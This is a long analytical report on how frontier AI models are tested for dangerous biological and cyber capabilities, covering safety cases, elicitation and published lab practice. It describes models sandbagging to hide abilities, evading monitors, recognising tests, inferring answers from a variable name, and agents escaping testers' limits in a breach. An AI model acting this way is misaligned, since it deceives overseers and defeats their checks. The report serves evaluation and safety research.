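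OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, but says in the same document that its evaluations give a lower bound on what the model can do. These statements are compatible because the upper bound covers only the ability that refusals could have hidden on those questions in that run. OpenAI acknowledges that better prompts, further training, longer runs or different tools might bring out more ability, and any of these could turn some wrong answers into correct ones.

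Neither adjustment works well for long tasks. If a model refuses the third of 32 steps in a simulated attack, nobody knows how many of the remaining steps it would have completed. Counting the whole attack as a success would greatly overstate the danger, and leaving out the attempt would discard the evidence. Emulation teams therefore rely more on helpful-only models, unless their profile describes an attacker who has to deal with the safeguards.

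OpenAI went further in 2025 while preparing to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain. Its researchers acted as an adversary able to retrain the model. They trained it to comply with harmful requests and then to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using web browsing for the biology tasks and hacking exercises for the cyber tasks. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" threshold in both areas. It might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from downloadable models.

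This is much stronger evidence than a test of the model as released, because it includes the most obvious step a capable attacker would take. It is human-bounding elicitation with a demanding actor profile. But the evidence weakens over time as others develop better training methods.

### When a model hides an ability

Sandbagging is harder to deal with because a model that deliberately fails may look just like one that can't do the task. Helpful-only training doesn't necessarily solve this because, as Clymer explains in the post for Redwood Research, it removes a tendency to underperform only if the tendency shows up during training. A general reluctance to help with dangerous tasks would show up often, so the training would probably remove it. But a model might sandbag only on a few especially important tests, in which case the tendency might not show up during training.

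Coverage evaluations make underelicitation easier to detect because they provide many results to compare. Models usually do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, and new models tend to continue the trend of earlier ones. A model that solves difficult network problems but fails simple ones involving backups should make testers suspicious. Clymer argues that if a sandbagging model underperforms on only a few tasks, the pattern stands out, and if it underperforms on many, developers working to improve the model are likely to train the behaviour away. This protection is weaker for unfamiliar skills, since testers don't know what score to expect.

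The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may behave differently when something in a task suggests that it is a test. A realistic emulation, such as a replica hospital full of plausible records, may contain fewer such clues than a list of exam questions. But a model can notice clues without mentioning them, so testers can't conclude from its silence that it believed the task was real.

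When Clymer wrote the post, models seemed barely able to reason their way to selective sandbagging, and Clymer thought testers could probably rely on helpful-only models for the time being. That is no longer a safe assumption. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests, its monitors often failed to detect this.

The main remedy is to train the model on the kind of task that the testers want to measure. They divide the tasks into two sets, train the model to do well on one, and measure it on the other. For this to work, the model must also sandbag on the training tasks, the training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must actually change its behaviour. Redwood Research sets out several ways in which these conditions can fail:

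- With only ten tasks, split into two sets of five, the one task on which the model sandbags may be in the set used for measurement, so the training never affects it.
- Human graders may not be able to tell a mediocre answer from the model's best one, especially if the model is better than they are at the task.
- Training on human examples may teach the model to work as a person would, even if it could do better in its own way. On RE-Bench, for instance, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.
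- A model may recognise that a person wrote the examples and continue to underperform when it writes its own answers.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested the remedy on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. They trained the models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Training on a few good examples of a task was often enough to recover the ability fully. It often also recovered abilities in other tasks, even those with different passwords. When the researchers had no examples and could only grade the model's answers, training still often worked, but less reliably.

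AISI made the problem harder in 2025 by setting two teams against each other. One team produced five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and the other tried to work out which ones but couldn't do so reliably. Methods that used only the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, and methods that examined the models' internal activity produced false alarms. Better prompts didn't consistently recover the hidden abilities, but training on just one correct example of the task did.

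The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how well it can perform after a little training, whatever the reason for its earlier score. The higher score is directly relevant when attackers could retrain the model themselves. It may be too high for attackers with only an ordinary account, because the training could have taught the model something new.

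These experiments are encouraging, but the researchers chose how the models would hide their abilities, and training might not so easily remove sandbagging that a model learned by itself. The researchers also had correct examples to train on. Developers may have few such examples for the most dangerous tasks, or prefer not to create them, and nobody could write one for a skill that no human has.

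## Which safety claims can each design support?

One example is enough to prove that a model can help somebody cause a certain harm. If a model disables a hospital's backups in a single run, the team knows that it can do so, at least on that network and with those tools. Even after a thousand failed runs, the team needs further premises to conclude that the model lacks the ability, because that conclusion covers every attacker, every route and every tool that people might build around the model.

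Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. They consider this a basic limit of current testing because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out the best a model can do. Even a model that narrowly fails every component of a task might pick up what it lacks from information in its prompt.

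In practice, people accept some upper bounds. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, consider GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and few people would disagree. But this confidence comes from the enormous gap between GPT-2's abilities and what any dangerous task would require. When a model is close to a threshold, the conclusion depends much more on the premises.

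Successes need some interpretation too, because a model that passes one item on a list, or finishes a cyber range that has no defenders, may still fail in a real attack.

### From a test result to a claim about risk

A developer usually wants to claim that releasing a model adds no unacceptable risk. Neither design shows this directly, and each needs a different premise to get there:

| | Coverage evaluation | Adversary emulation |
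|---|---|---|
| Direct result | The model failed on every item of list L under elicitation E | An actor with profile A and budget B, using the model, failed in setting V |
| Main premise | L is complete: the model can't add unacceptable risk without succeeding at something on L | A, with budget B, is at least as dangerous as every relevant actor |
| Further premise | E brings out at least as much ability as attackers could | V is no harder than the real targets |

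A dangerous model could pass either kind of evaluation. A coverage team may have left out a route to harm, and an emulation team may have imitated the wrong attacker.

Current models also rarely produce the strict coverage result, because they pass many of the items. The hospital team could use the bottleneck argument instead, but the team would still need to know all the routes.

Attackers differ in more than skill, so the emulation premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, even though the team can imitate a stronger attacker than the one it worries about. If skilled professionals fail even with the model's help, a less skilled group that follows the same path with the same resources should fail too, but a group with more time might succeed. Suppose the professionals have a 1 percent chance of success per attempt and time for ten independent attempts. They will succeed at least once about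 10 percent of the time. Amateurs with half that chance per attempt, but time for 200 attempts, will succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time.

Testing with a stronger attacker also teaches the team little about people who use another method or choose another target. The professionals might try to break in through e-mail because they know that method best. If they failed, the team still wouldn't know much about whether a hospital employee who already has a password could succeed, or whether a group could break into a small clinic with no security staff.

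The argument doesn't hold if the stronger attacker succeeds without the model. Professionals who reach the records 80 percent of the time with or without the model get no uplift, but the model might still help amateurs a great deal. The team can therefore infer that weaker attackers would fail on the same path where a stronger one failed, but not that they would get no uplift because a stronger one got none.

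### Three assumptions behind both designs

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out three assumptions that evaluators make when they treat poor test results as evidence that an existing model is safe. The assumptions apply to both designs, but they cause trouble in different places:

| Assumption | In a coverage evaluation | In an adversary emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling: evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Most of the argument depends on this, because testers examine only what they listed | The attackers may find unlisted routes, but only towards one goal in one setting |
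| Proxy validity: a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one | This must hold for each item, and testers must know how the items combine | The attempt includes the links between steps, but the replica must resemble real targets |
| Elicitation: testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | Testers must do this for every item, often with a small budget for each | Testers must match what the chosen attacker could achieve |

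Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify all three assumptions for human misuse, but that it would be difficult. They have to find the routes that malicious people could find, and get as much out of the model as those people could. Evaluators can also have advantages over ordinary users, such as a helpful-only model and the ability to retrain it. Those advantages are smaller against a state with its own specialists. They largely disappear if somebody steals the model or the developer lets anyone download it, so a safety claim that relies on them also relies on the developer's security.

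A model acting on its own is harder to assess because testers can no longer use human ability as the standard. The model might find a route that no person has considered, or complete a dangerous task without the skill that the proxy measures. It might also use abilities that the testers failed to bring out. An emulation team can't base its profile on past attackers or stop once it has matched their budget, because the model is now both the attacker and the tool.

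The breach of Hugging Face somewhat supports this argument, since OpenAI's agents found a way out that their testers hadn't closed. But human intruders also exploit unknown software flaws, so the incident is weaker evidence that models will find routes humans can't understand.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and they want outside experts to review the justifications. That would be useful even to people who reject their pessimism. They also propose that high-risk development stop if the assumptions don't hold with very high probability. This rule is far more demanding, because they believe nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions for autonomous systems.

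### An inability argument, step by step

Developers can make their premises explicit in a safety case, which argues step by step that a system is safe enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: its scope, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases, and Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes that they are becoming more prominent in leading AI developers' safety policies.

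An inability argument is a safety case resting on the claim that the model can't do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* sketches one for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and it supports this in four steps:

1. It divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Every attack belongs to one group or the other, so this list is complete by definition.
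2. It breaks conventional attacks into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical expertise who uses the model to find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. It chooses proxy tasks for finding and exploiting flaws, with pass marks based on how well people at different skill levels perform.
4. It reports that the system scored below the pass mark, and gives evidence that the testers elicited its abilities properly.

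Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Even this inability argument therefore depends partly on measures other than showing that the system lacks a dangerous capability.

To shorten the second step, the template lets developers concentrate on the "easiest" combinations, which require the least sophisticated abilities. If a system can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models, but Irregular's difficulty ratings only roughly predicted what models could solve.

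The template also includes separate claims of completeness. Developers are supposed to justify their choice of attack combinations, for example by asking outside experts to check it. But the template explicitly assumes, without offering evidence, that it identifies every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every important cause of underelicitation.

### Challenges to the argument

Safety engineers call a reason why an argument might fail a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, estimated how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to hold. They asked 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. The table sets these estimates beside the help that each design could offer:

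| Defeater | Estimated chance | Possible help |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks cause harm before monitoring catches them | 71% | Little from either design |
| Developers are reluctant to shut a system down | 67% | None from either design |
| Serious attack methods remain secret | 69% | Emulation, if the attackers can choose their own route |
| Evaluators under pressure choose tasks the model does badly on | 66% | Coverage, if outsiders can check the list |
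| Combined scores miss real-world ability | 68% | Emulation of a whole attack |
| Evaluators don't know about the latest tools | 62% | Emulation with attackers' tools, plus a safety margin |
| Attackers have better data for retraining the model | 73% | Mainly a safety margin |
| The model schemes and gets around retraining | 19% | Coverage, through suspicious patterns across tasks |

These numbers are rough. Repeating the whole process gave similar answers, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. The estimates also don't measure how much each defeater would weaken the argument. The most useful result is that seven of the eight defeaters looked likely to hold unless the developer did more work. Testing alone would not be enough, because no evaluation can make a company willing to withdraw a profitable model.

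Barrett and colleagues also calculated how doubt about individual parts of the argument lowers confidence in the argument. One small fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. For 95 percent confidence in the fragment, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each part, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 95 percent confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would fall to about 70 percent.

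This calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and a full safety case would have many more of them. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer short arguments, because a long list of well-supported claims can still leave substantial doubt about the conclusion.

### What an outside review found

The gap between a test result and a safety claim became clear when outsiders examined a real inability argument. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer doesn't share. It argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked both.

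Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months reviewing this argument. They judged that the results gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini couldn't reliably do the tasks DeepMind had set, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that hadn't required exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error made the trading firm Knight Capital send out over four million orders in 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system made a change that ordinary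 checks didn't stop.

The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. The Knight Capital incident is a weaker one, because its losses were below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as their financial threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily a saboteur could cause similar damage. But DeepMind's argument depends on the premise that severe harm requires stealth, and one plausible route without stealth is enough to cast doubt on that premise.

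The reviewers held the safety case to the standard of a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or intended it only as research. As research, it deserves credit for stating its argument clearly enough for outsiders to find the weak points.

DeepMind argued indirectly, inferring that Gemini couldn't cause the harm because it lacked certain necessary skills. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) recommends direct arguments where possible, based on tests in which the model attempts the harmful task itself under realistic conditions. An indirect argument needs the extra assumption that the list of skills covers every way the model could succeed. A model might also make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another.

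Direct arguments can be very expensive, however. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a standard of 99 percent confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1 percent of attempts at each task. Meeting that standard would take about 4,600 independent attempts per task, even if the model failed every time. They also say that realistic tests of manipulation need human participants, so few developers could meet the standard.

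### How one design can repair the other

Adversary emulation can supply some of the evidence that the cyber template lacks. If attackers who choose their own route keep using steps on the coverage team's list, the list becomes more credible. If they get in some other way, the team has found a gap in the list.

Coverage results can help an emulation team choose what to test. If the grid shows that the model is unusually good at attacking medical devices, the team can have some of its recruits start there. The team can also use the grid to decide which other attackers to imitate, since a model that is weak at writing code but good at deceiving staff might be more useful to a fraudster than to the group with one programmer.

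The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, combines breadth with specific scenarios. Companies list possible risks and develop scenarios for each serious one they identify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the code also calls for elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors. Emulation teams use a similar standard.

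Using both designs adds the most confidence when they could go wrong for different reasons. Suppose the coverage argument and the emulation argument each have a 20 percent chance of being unsound. If these chances are independent, there is a 4 percent chance that both arguments are unsound. But if the arguments share a premise that has a 10 percent chance of being false, such as the belief that neither team missed a hidden ability, and are otherwise independent, that figure rises to about 11 percent, even though each argument still has a 20 percent chance of being unsound.

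A developer can reduce this overlap by giving the two evaluations to different teams with different tools and experts. Adding more tests of the same kind helps less. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's safety case, objects that the claims about stealth and situational awareness rest on the same proxy-testing method.

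### Safety margins and expiry dates

Tools may improve later, so developers can leave a safety margin between what the model can do now and what would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can manage only a much simpler version, a modest improvement in tools probably won't make it dangerous.

Suppose the hospital team decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete attacks that take a specialist 16 hours, and finds that the current model can manage two-hour attacks. The margin is a factor of eight, or three doublings. If better tools double the length of attack the model can manage every d months, the margin lasts for

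d × log₂(16/2) = 3d

months. With a doubling every six months, the claim would hold for 18 months. If the team had underelicited the model and it could really manage four-hour attacks, the claim would expire after 12 months. The team can't know d in advance, and one new tool could produce a sudden jump, so it needs to watch for such changes as well as set a date.

Coverage teams can build this kind of margin with tasks of graded difficulty. An emulation team can instead give its attackers more money, time or expert help than real attackers would have. If the team's attackers still don't come close to the patient records, the result will probably hold after small improvements in tools. But if they fail only at the final step, the margin may be very small.

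Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer could write these limits into a safety case. Their example includes a buffer for one year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and another for further training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't withdraw the model at that point, so before release it needs to consider improvements much further into the future.

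The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found no statement of how long it would remain valid or what evidence would invalidate it. They considered this a serious omission because developers want some of the abilities in question. For example, a model is more useful when it better understands its situation, so ordinary product development could gradually undermine the safety case.

The European code includes some of these precautions. It uses risk tiers with safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies must also reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for instance because a model's capabilities have changed materially. An annual review is a sensible minimum, but a thin safety margin could disappear in much less than a year.

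### When the model can do it

Once testing shows that a model can meaningfully help with a particular harm, the developer can no longer make an inability argument about that harm. Clymer and colleagues expect this to happen to any sufficiently useful model, because one that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, or that the model will reliably behave well. The second argument covers misuse only if the model also withstands users' attempts to manipulate it.

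*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible argument about safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the protected model to fulfil them. The developer measures how long this takes and estimates how many real attackers would be willing to spend that much time. It keeps testing after release so that it can strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk becomes too high.

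This argument needs both breadth and a realistic attacker. The requests must represent the help people would seek along the chosen path to harm. The red team must be more competent on average than the attackers it stands in for, and must have comparable resources and good incentives. In this example the attackers are individual novices with less than $30,000, so the conclusion wouldn't cover an expert group or a state.

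*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* argues that relying on safeguards makes many of the old defeaters less damaging, and sees a strong case for dropping the inability part of its argument. It considers the risk that a model will recognise a test and change its behaviour to be serious for the inability claims but irrelevant to the control measures. However, this risk does matter for some safeguards. If a developer relies partly on the model's own refusals, the model must behave in tests as it will after release, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues include this among their premises.

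Their argument also assumes that the model can add to the risk only by helping novices along the one path they studied. That assumption is an inability claim about every other path and kind of attacker. A developer with good safeguards for one danger therefore still needs capability tests for the others, and a reason to believe that it hasn't overlooked any.

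## Where does the published practice of frontier labs fall?

In biology, the leading labs mostly test bottlenecks and then ask experts to interpret the results. In cybersecurity, where a model can attempt a whole attack by itself, their testing is closer to adversary emulation. The labs differ most in which evidence decides the outcome. Anthropic's recent models reach most of the thresholds on its automated biology tests, so Anthropic relies on experts' accounts of what the models still do badly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falls short on OpenAI's hardest biology tests, and OpenAI relies on those failures.

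### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

In September 2026 Anthropic published a single system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users have access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic tests for two levels of chemical and biological risk, and defines each by the kind of attacker a model could help. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage and then use them. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team trying to develop a new weapon could use it instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the work would otherwise require.

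Anthropic finds it difficult to say with confidence whether a model reaches CB-1, and treats Mythos 5.1 as though it does. A firmer answer would change little because Anthropic had already built the matching protections for earlier models, and the open question was whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-2.

Anthropic ran five kinds of automated test and decided in advance what score on each would be notable:

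| Test | Relevant to | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology troubleshooting with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | CB-1 | Meeting all criteria for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above three quarters of human participants; a higher mark is the best human | Reached the lower mark |
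| Predicting which altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Reached |

The only clear failure was on the screening test, which Anthropic plans to drop. The test's automatic scorer can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would never work in a laboratory.

Mythos 5.1 passed both CB-2 tests, but Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic considers passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold, so it relied on human judgment to decide. Google takes the same view of its multiple-choice questions.

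### What Anthropic's experts found

Specialists in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help on the same 0-to-4 scale they had used for Mythos Preview. The median rating in biology was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. According to Anthropic, no expert has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading expert.

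A panel of three experts is too small to settle much. Even if three randomly chosen experts all withheld the top rating, up to 63 percent of such experts could still be willing to give it, at 95 percent confidence. The split between two high ratings and a zero also suggests that the result depends heavily on who asks the questions. The written comments are probably more informative than the ratings, because several people independently described the same faults.

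Anthropic also ran what it calls a beneficial tabletop exercise with Frontier Design Group, an outside firm. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist. The task was defensive, but it tested whether a model can supply expertise that a team lacks, which CB-2 depends on.

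The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

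This is the strongest evidence in the card that the model might be close to CB-2. It is still weak, because there were only five teams and none worked without the model. The specialists also may not have been among the few people in the world CB-2 refers to, and they noticed technical problems the model had missed, such as a conflict between resistance genes.

For the first time, Anthropic also asked scientists on its fellowship programme to try to design a new or enhanced agent with the model's help. The model contributed a lot to the choice of approach, but the graders considered the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers.

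Anthropic named four weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2:

- It rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and tended to settle on the same design however people prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing, including weak plans, and was too optimistic until challenged.
- It almost never invented citations, but sometimes misrepresented what the cited work had found.
- It gave estimates without hedging them and wrote laboratory plans that ignored stated limits on space or staff.

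Better prompts and software partly corrected these faults, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. This matters for CB-2 because a well-resourced team could make the same improvements. Suspected flaws in the helpful-only version also lowered Anthropic's confidence in the result.

This part of Anthropic's practice is closer to emulation than to coverage. The experts worked through whole scenarios, and the thresholds specify particular attackers, but the participants weren't imitating those attackers. A full emulation of CB-2 would give a capable team with no leading specialist the model, a large budget and several months, and compare it with a similar team that lacked the model.

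### Anthropic's other risk areas

Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. For cybersecurity, it therefore relies on safeguards rather than arguing that the models are incapable. It set these safeguards to block some harmless requests as well, to leave a wider safety margin.

For AI research, Anthropic has stopped running many of its automated tests because recent models have beaten the best human scores. Instead, it looks at whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress. It answered no to both for Mythos 5.1, based mainly on its staff's daily use of the model and on internal measurements, many of which it doesn't publish.

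A preset threshold still leaves a developer much room for judgment, as one test of influence campaigns shows. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had become too good for the test to distinguish between them and because the targets were simulated. Both are good reasons to distrust the test, but a developer that questions a test after a high score should not have taken much reassurance from a low one.

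### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

Anthropic released the next version two months later, on November 9, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) emphasises gains in science and coding. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives scores for some skills relevant to misuse. Scores rose from 79.1 to 85.1 percent on a protein-design test and from 61.7 to 76.3 percent on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. The same page lists a CyScenarioBench score of 61 percent for an OpenAI model, with the caveat that each lab's scores come from different tasks. Readers can use the scores to follow one lab's progress, but not to rank the labs.

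Anthropic again decided that the model hadn't reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, quotes the results of larger tabletop exercises. In these, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 14 of 16 in one on rare earths said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier exercise with Claude Opus 5.5.

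If the participants used all 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made them about seven times as fast. But that estimate is a guess about work that nobody did. The plans were much less impressive than the speedup, since no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

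Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed it. This is a serious problem when models improve in small steps, because each can look only slightly better than the last, and without a threshold set in advance, the developer never has to act. Anthropic could commit to a threshold, such as a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 from a team without specialists. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, as Anthropic's other thresholds are, but outsiders could check whether the company had kept to it.

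Anthropic's AI research threshold uses a doubling in speed as its standard, which has the benefit that people outside the company can dispute whether it has been crossed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated it as crossed, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

### OpenAI's tests of biological bottlenecks

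OpenAI's two biological thresholds resemble Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or completes the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

For the High level, OpenAI assumes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks. After the adjustment for refusals, GPT-6 Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests of this skill, all except the one about published laboratory protocols. OpenAI based most of the thresholds on how well people with doctorates or similar training did.

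As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, and it says trials in a real laboratory might still change that conclusion. It is considering retiring two of the three tests Astra passed because it thinks they may have become too easy to be useful.

To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new. All four ask the model to predict the results of unpublished experiments, so it can't have memorised the answers. Astra didn't reach the threshold on any of them:

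| What the model predicts | GPT-6 Astra, best version | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 | 0.529 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| How a virus of bacteria and its host evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 | Not given |

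OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and expects to change both the thresholds and the methods as it learns more. It set the last three after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

The choice of threshold can decide whether a model passes. Both companies use virus-shell tests developed by Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic counts a model's performance as notable if the model, using only its biological knowledge, beats a straightforward use of ESM-2, a freely available protein model. In OpenAI's version, ESM-2 scores 0.288 and the threshold is 0.600, about twice as high. Astra scored 0.528, which misses that threshold but easily beats ESM-2. OpenAI has good reason to set a higher threshold, because it gives its models 5,000 labelled examples to learn from and Anthropic gives none. But a reader who knew only that one company's model had passed and the other's had failed could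 easily draw the wrong conclusion about which was more capable.

OpenAI also retired two older design tests. In one, the model had to find the only protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. It wasn't supposed to know there was only one, but some unreleased versions inferred this from the name of a variable in the test software. In the other, a separate AI model scored the designs, so a high score might have meant only that the tested model had learned to copy the scorer's mistakes. OpenAI's new tests avoid this second problem by comparing predictions with real measurements.

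Like other bottleneck arguments, this one is weak if some routes avoid the bottleneck being tested. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 specialists to help define the bottlenecks for the Critical level, which include having creative ideas, designing something new, doing laboratory work, handling practical organisation, and automating a laboratory. All four new tests measure design. Failing them would be enough to rule out the Critical level if every route to a new weapon required the model to be good at design. But the Critical threshold concerns an expert, who might already have design skills or specialised software and need help with something else.

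Anthropic's experts assessed creative ideas and judgment more directly, and found Mythos 5.1 weak in both. The two companies' evidence concerns different models but is complementary. OpenAI's numbers are easier for others to reproduce and compare, and Anthropic's human exercises cover skills that no short test measures well.

SecureBio also ran its own tests on Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra scored about the same as or below GPT-5.6 Sol on some knowledge tests but did better on longer tasks. For example, it reproduced 83 percent of the published performance of several biological AI models, up from 69 percent. It was also the first model SecureBio had tested that produced workable protein designs within the time and computing limits. This falls far short of designing a pathogen, but it is a reason not to assume that Astra has no design skill.

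OpenAI considers scenarios with specific attackers, including lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders. It keeps the details secret because they could help an attacker, and it uses three of the scenarios mainly to test its safeguards. Its capability tests have no budget, deadline or human participant, so its biology work is in the middle of the scale.

### How OpenAI reached its Critical cyber rating

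OpenAI's cyber assessment relied much more on complete attacks. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted before it had finished testing. After only a few days of internal results and expert assessments, it warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. It then tightened security around the model and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules.

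Automated benchmarks provided some of the evidence, but several were too easy or otherwise flawed. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of known browser flaws, even at its lowest reasoning setting. In one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws that became public after the model's training cutoff. On another internal test, modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI uses, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, compared with 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

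The most direct evidence came from a test in which experts let the model, Astra, attack real, widely used software in a laboratory. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra had source code, ordinary research tools and web access, and could share the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

In the browser test, Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained greater privileges on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names.

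Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two teams may define "hardened" differently, but differences in elicitation could also explain the disagreement. OpenAI's experts concentrated on a few targets and ran many copies of the model for a very long time, whereas Irregular's largest suite had 226 challenges. If OpenAI had used only the broader suite, it would have had less evidence for the Critical rating.

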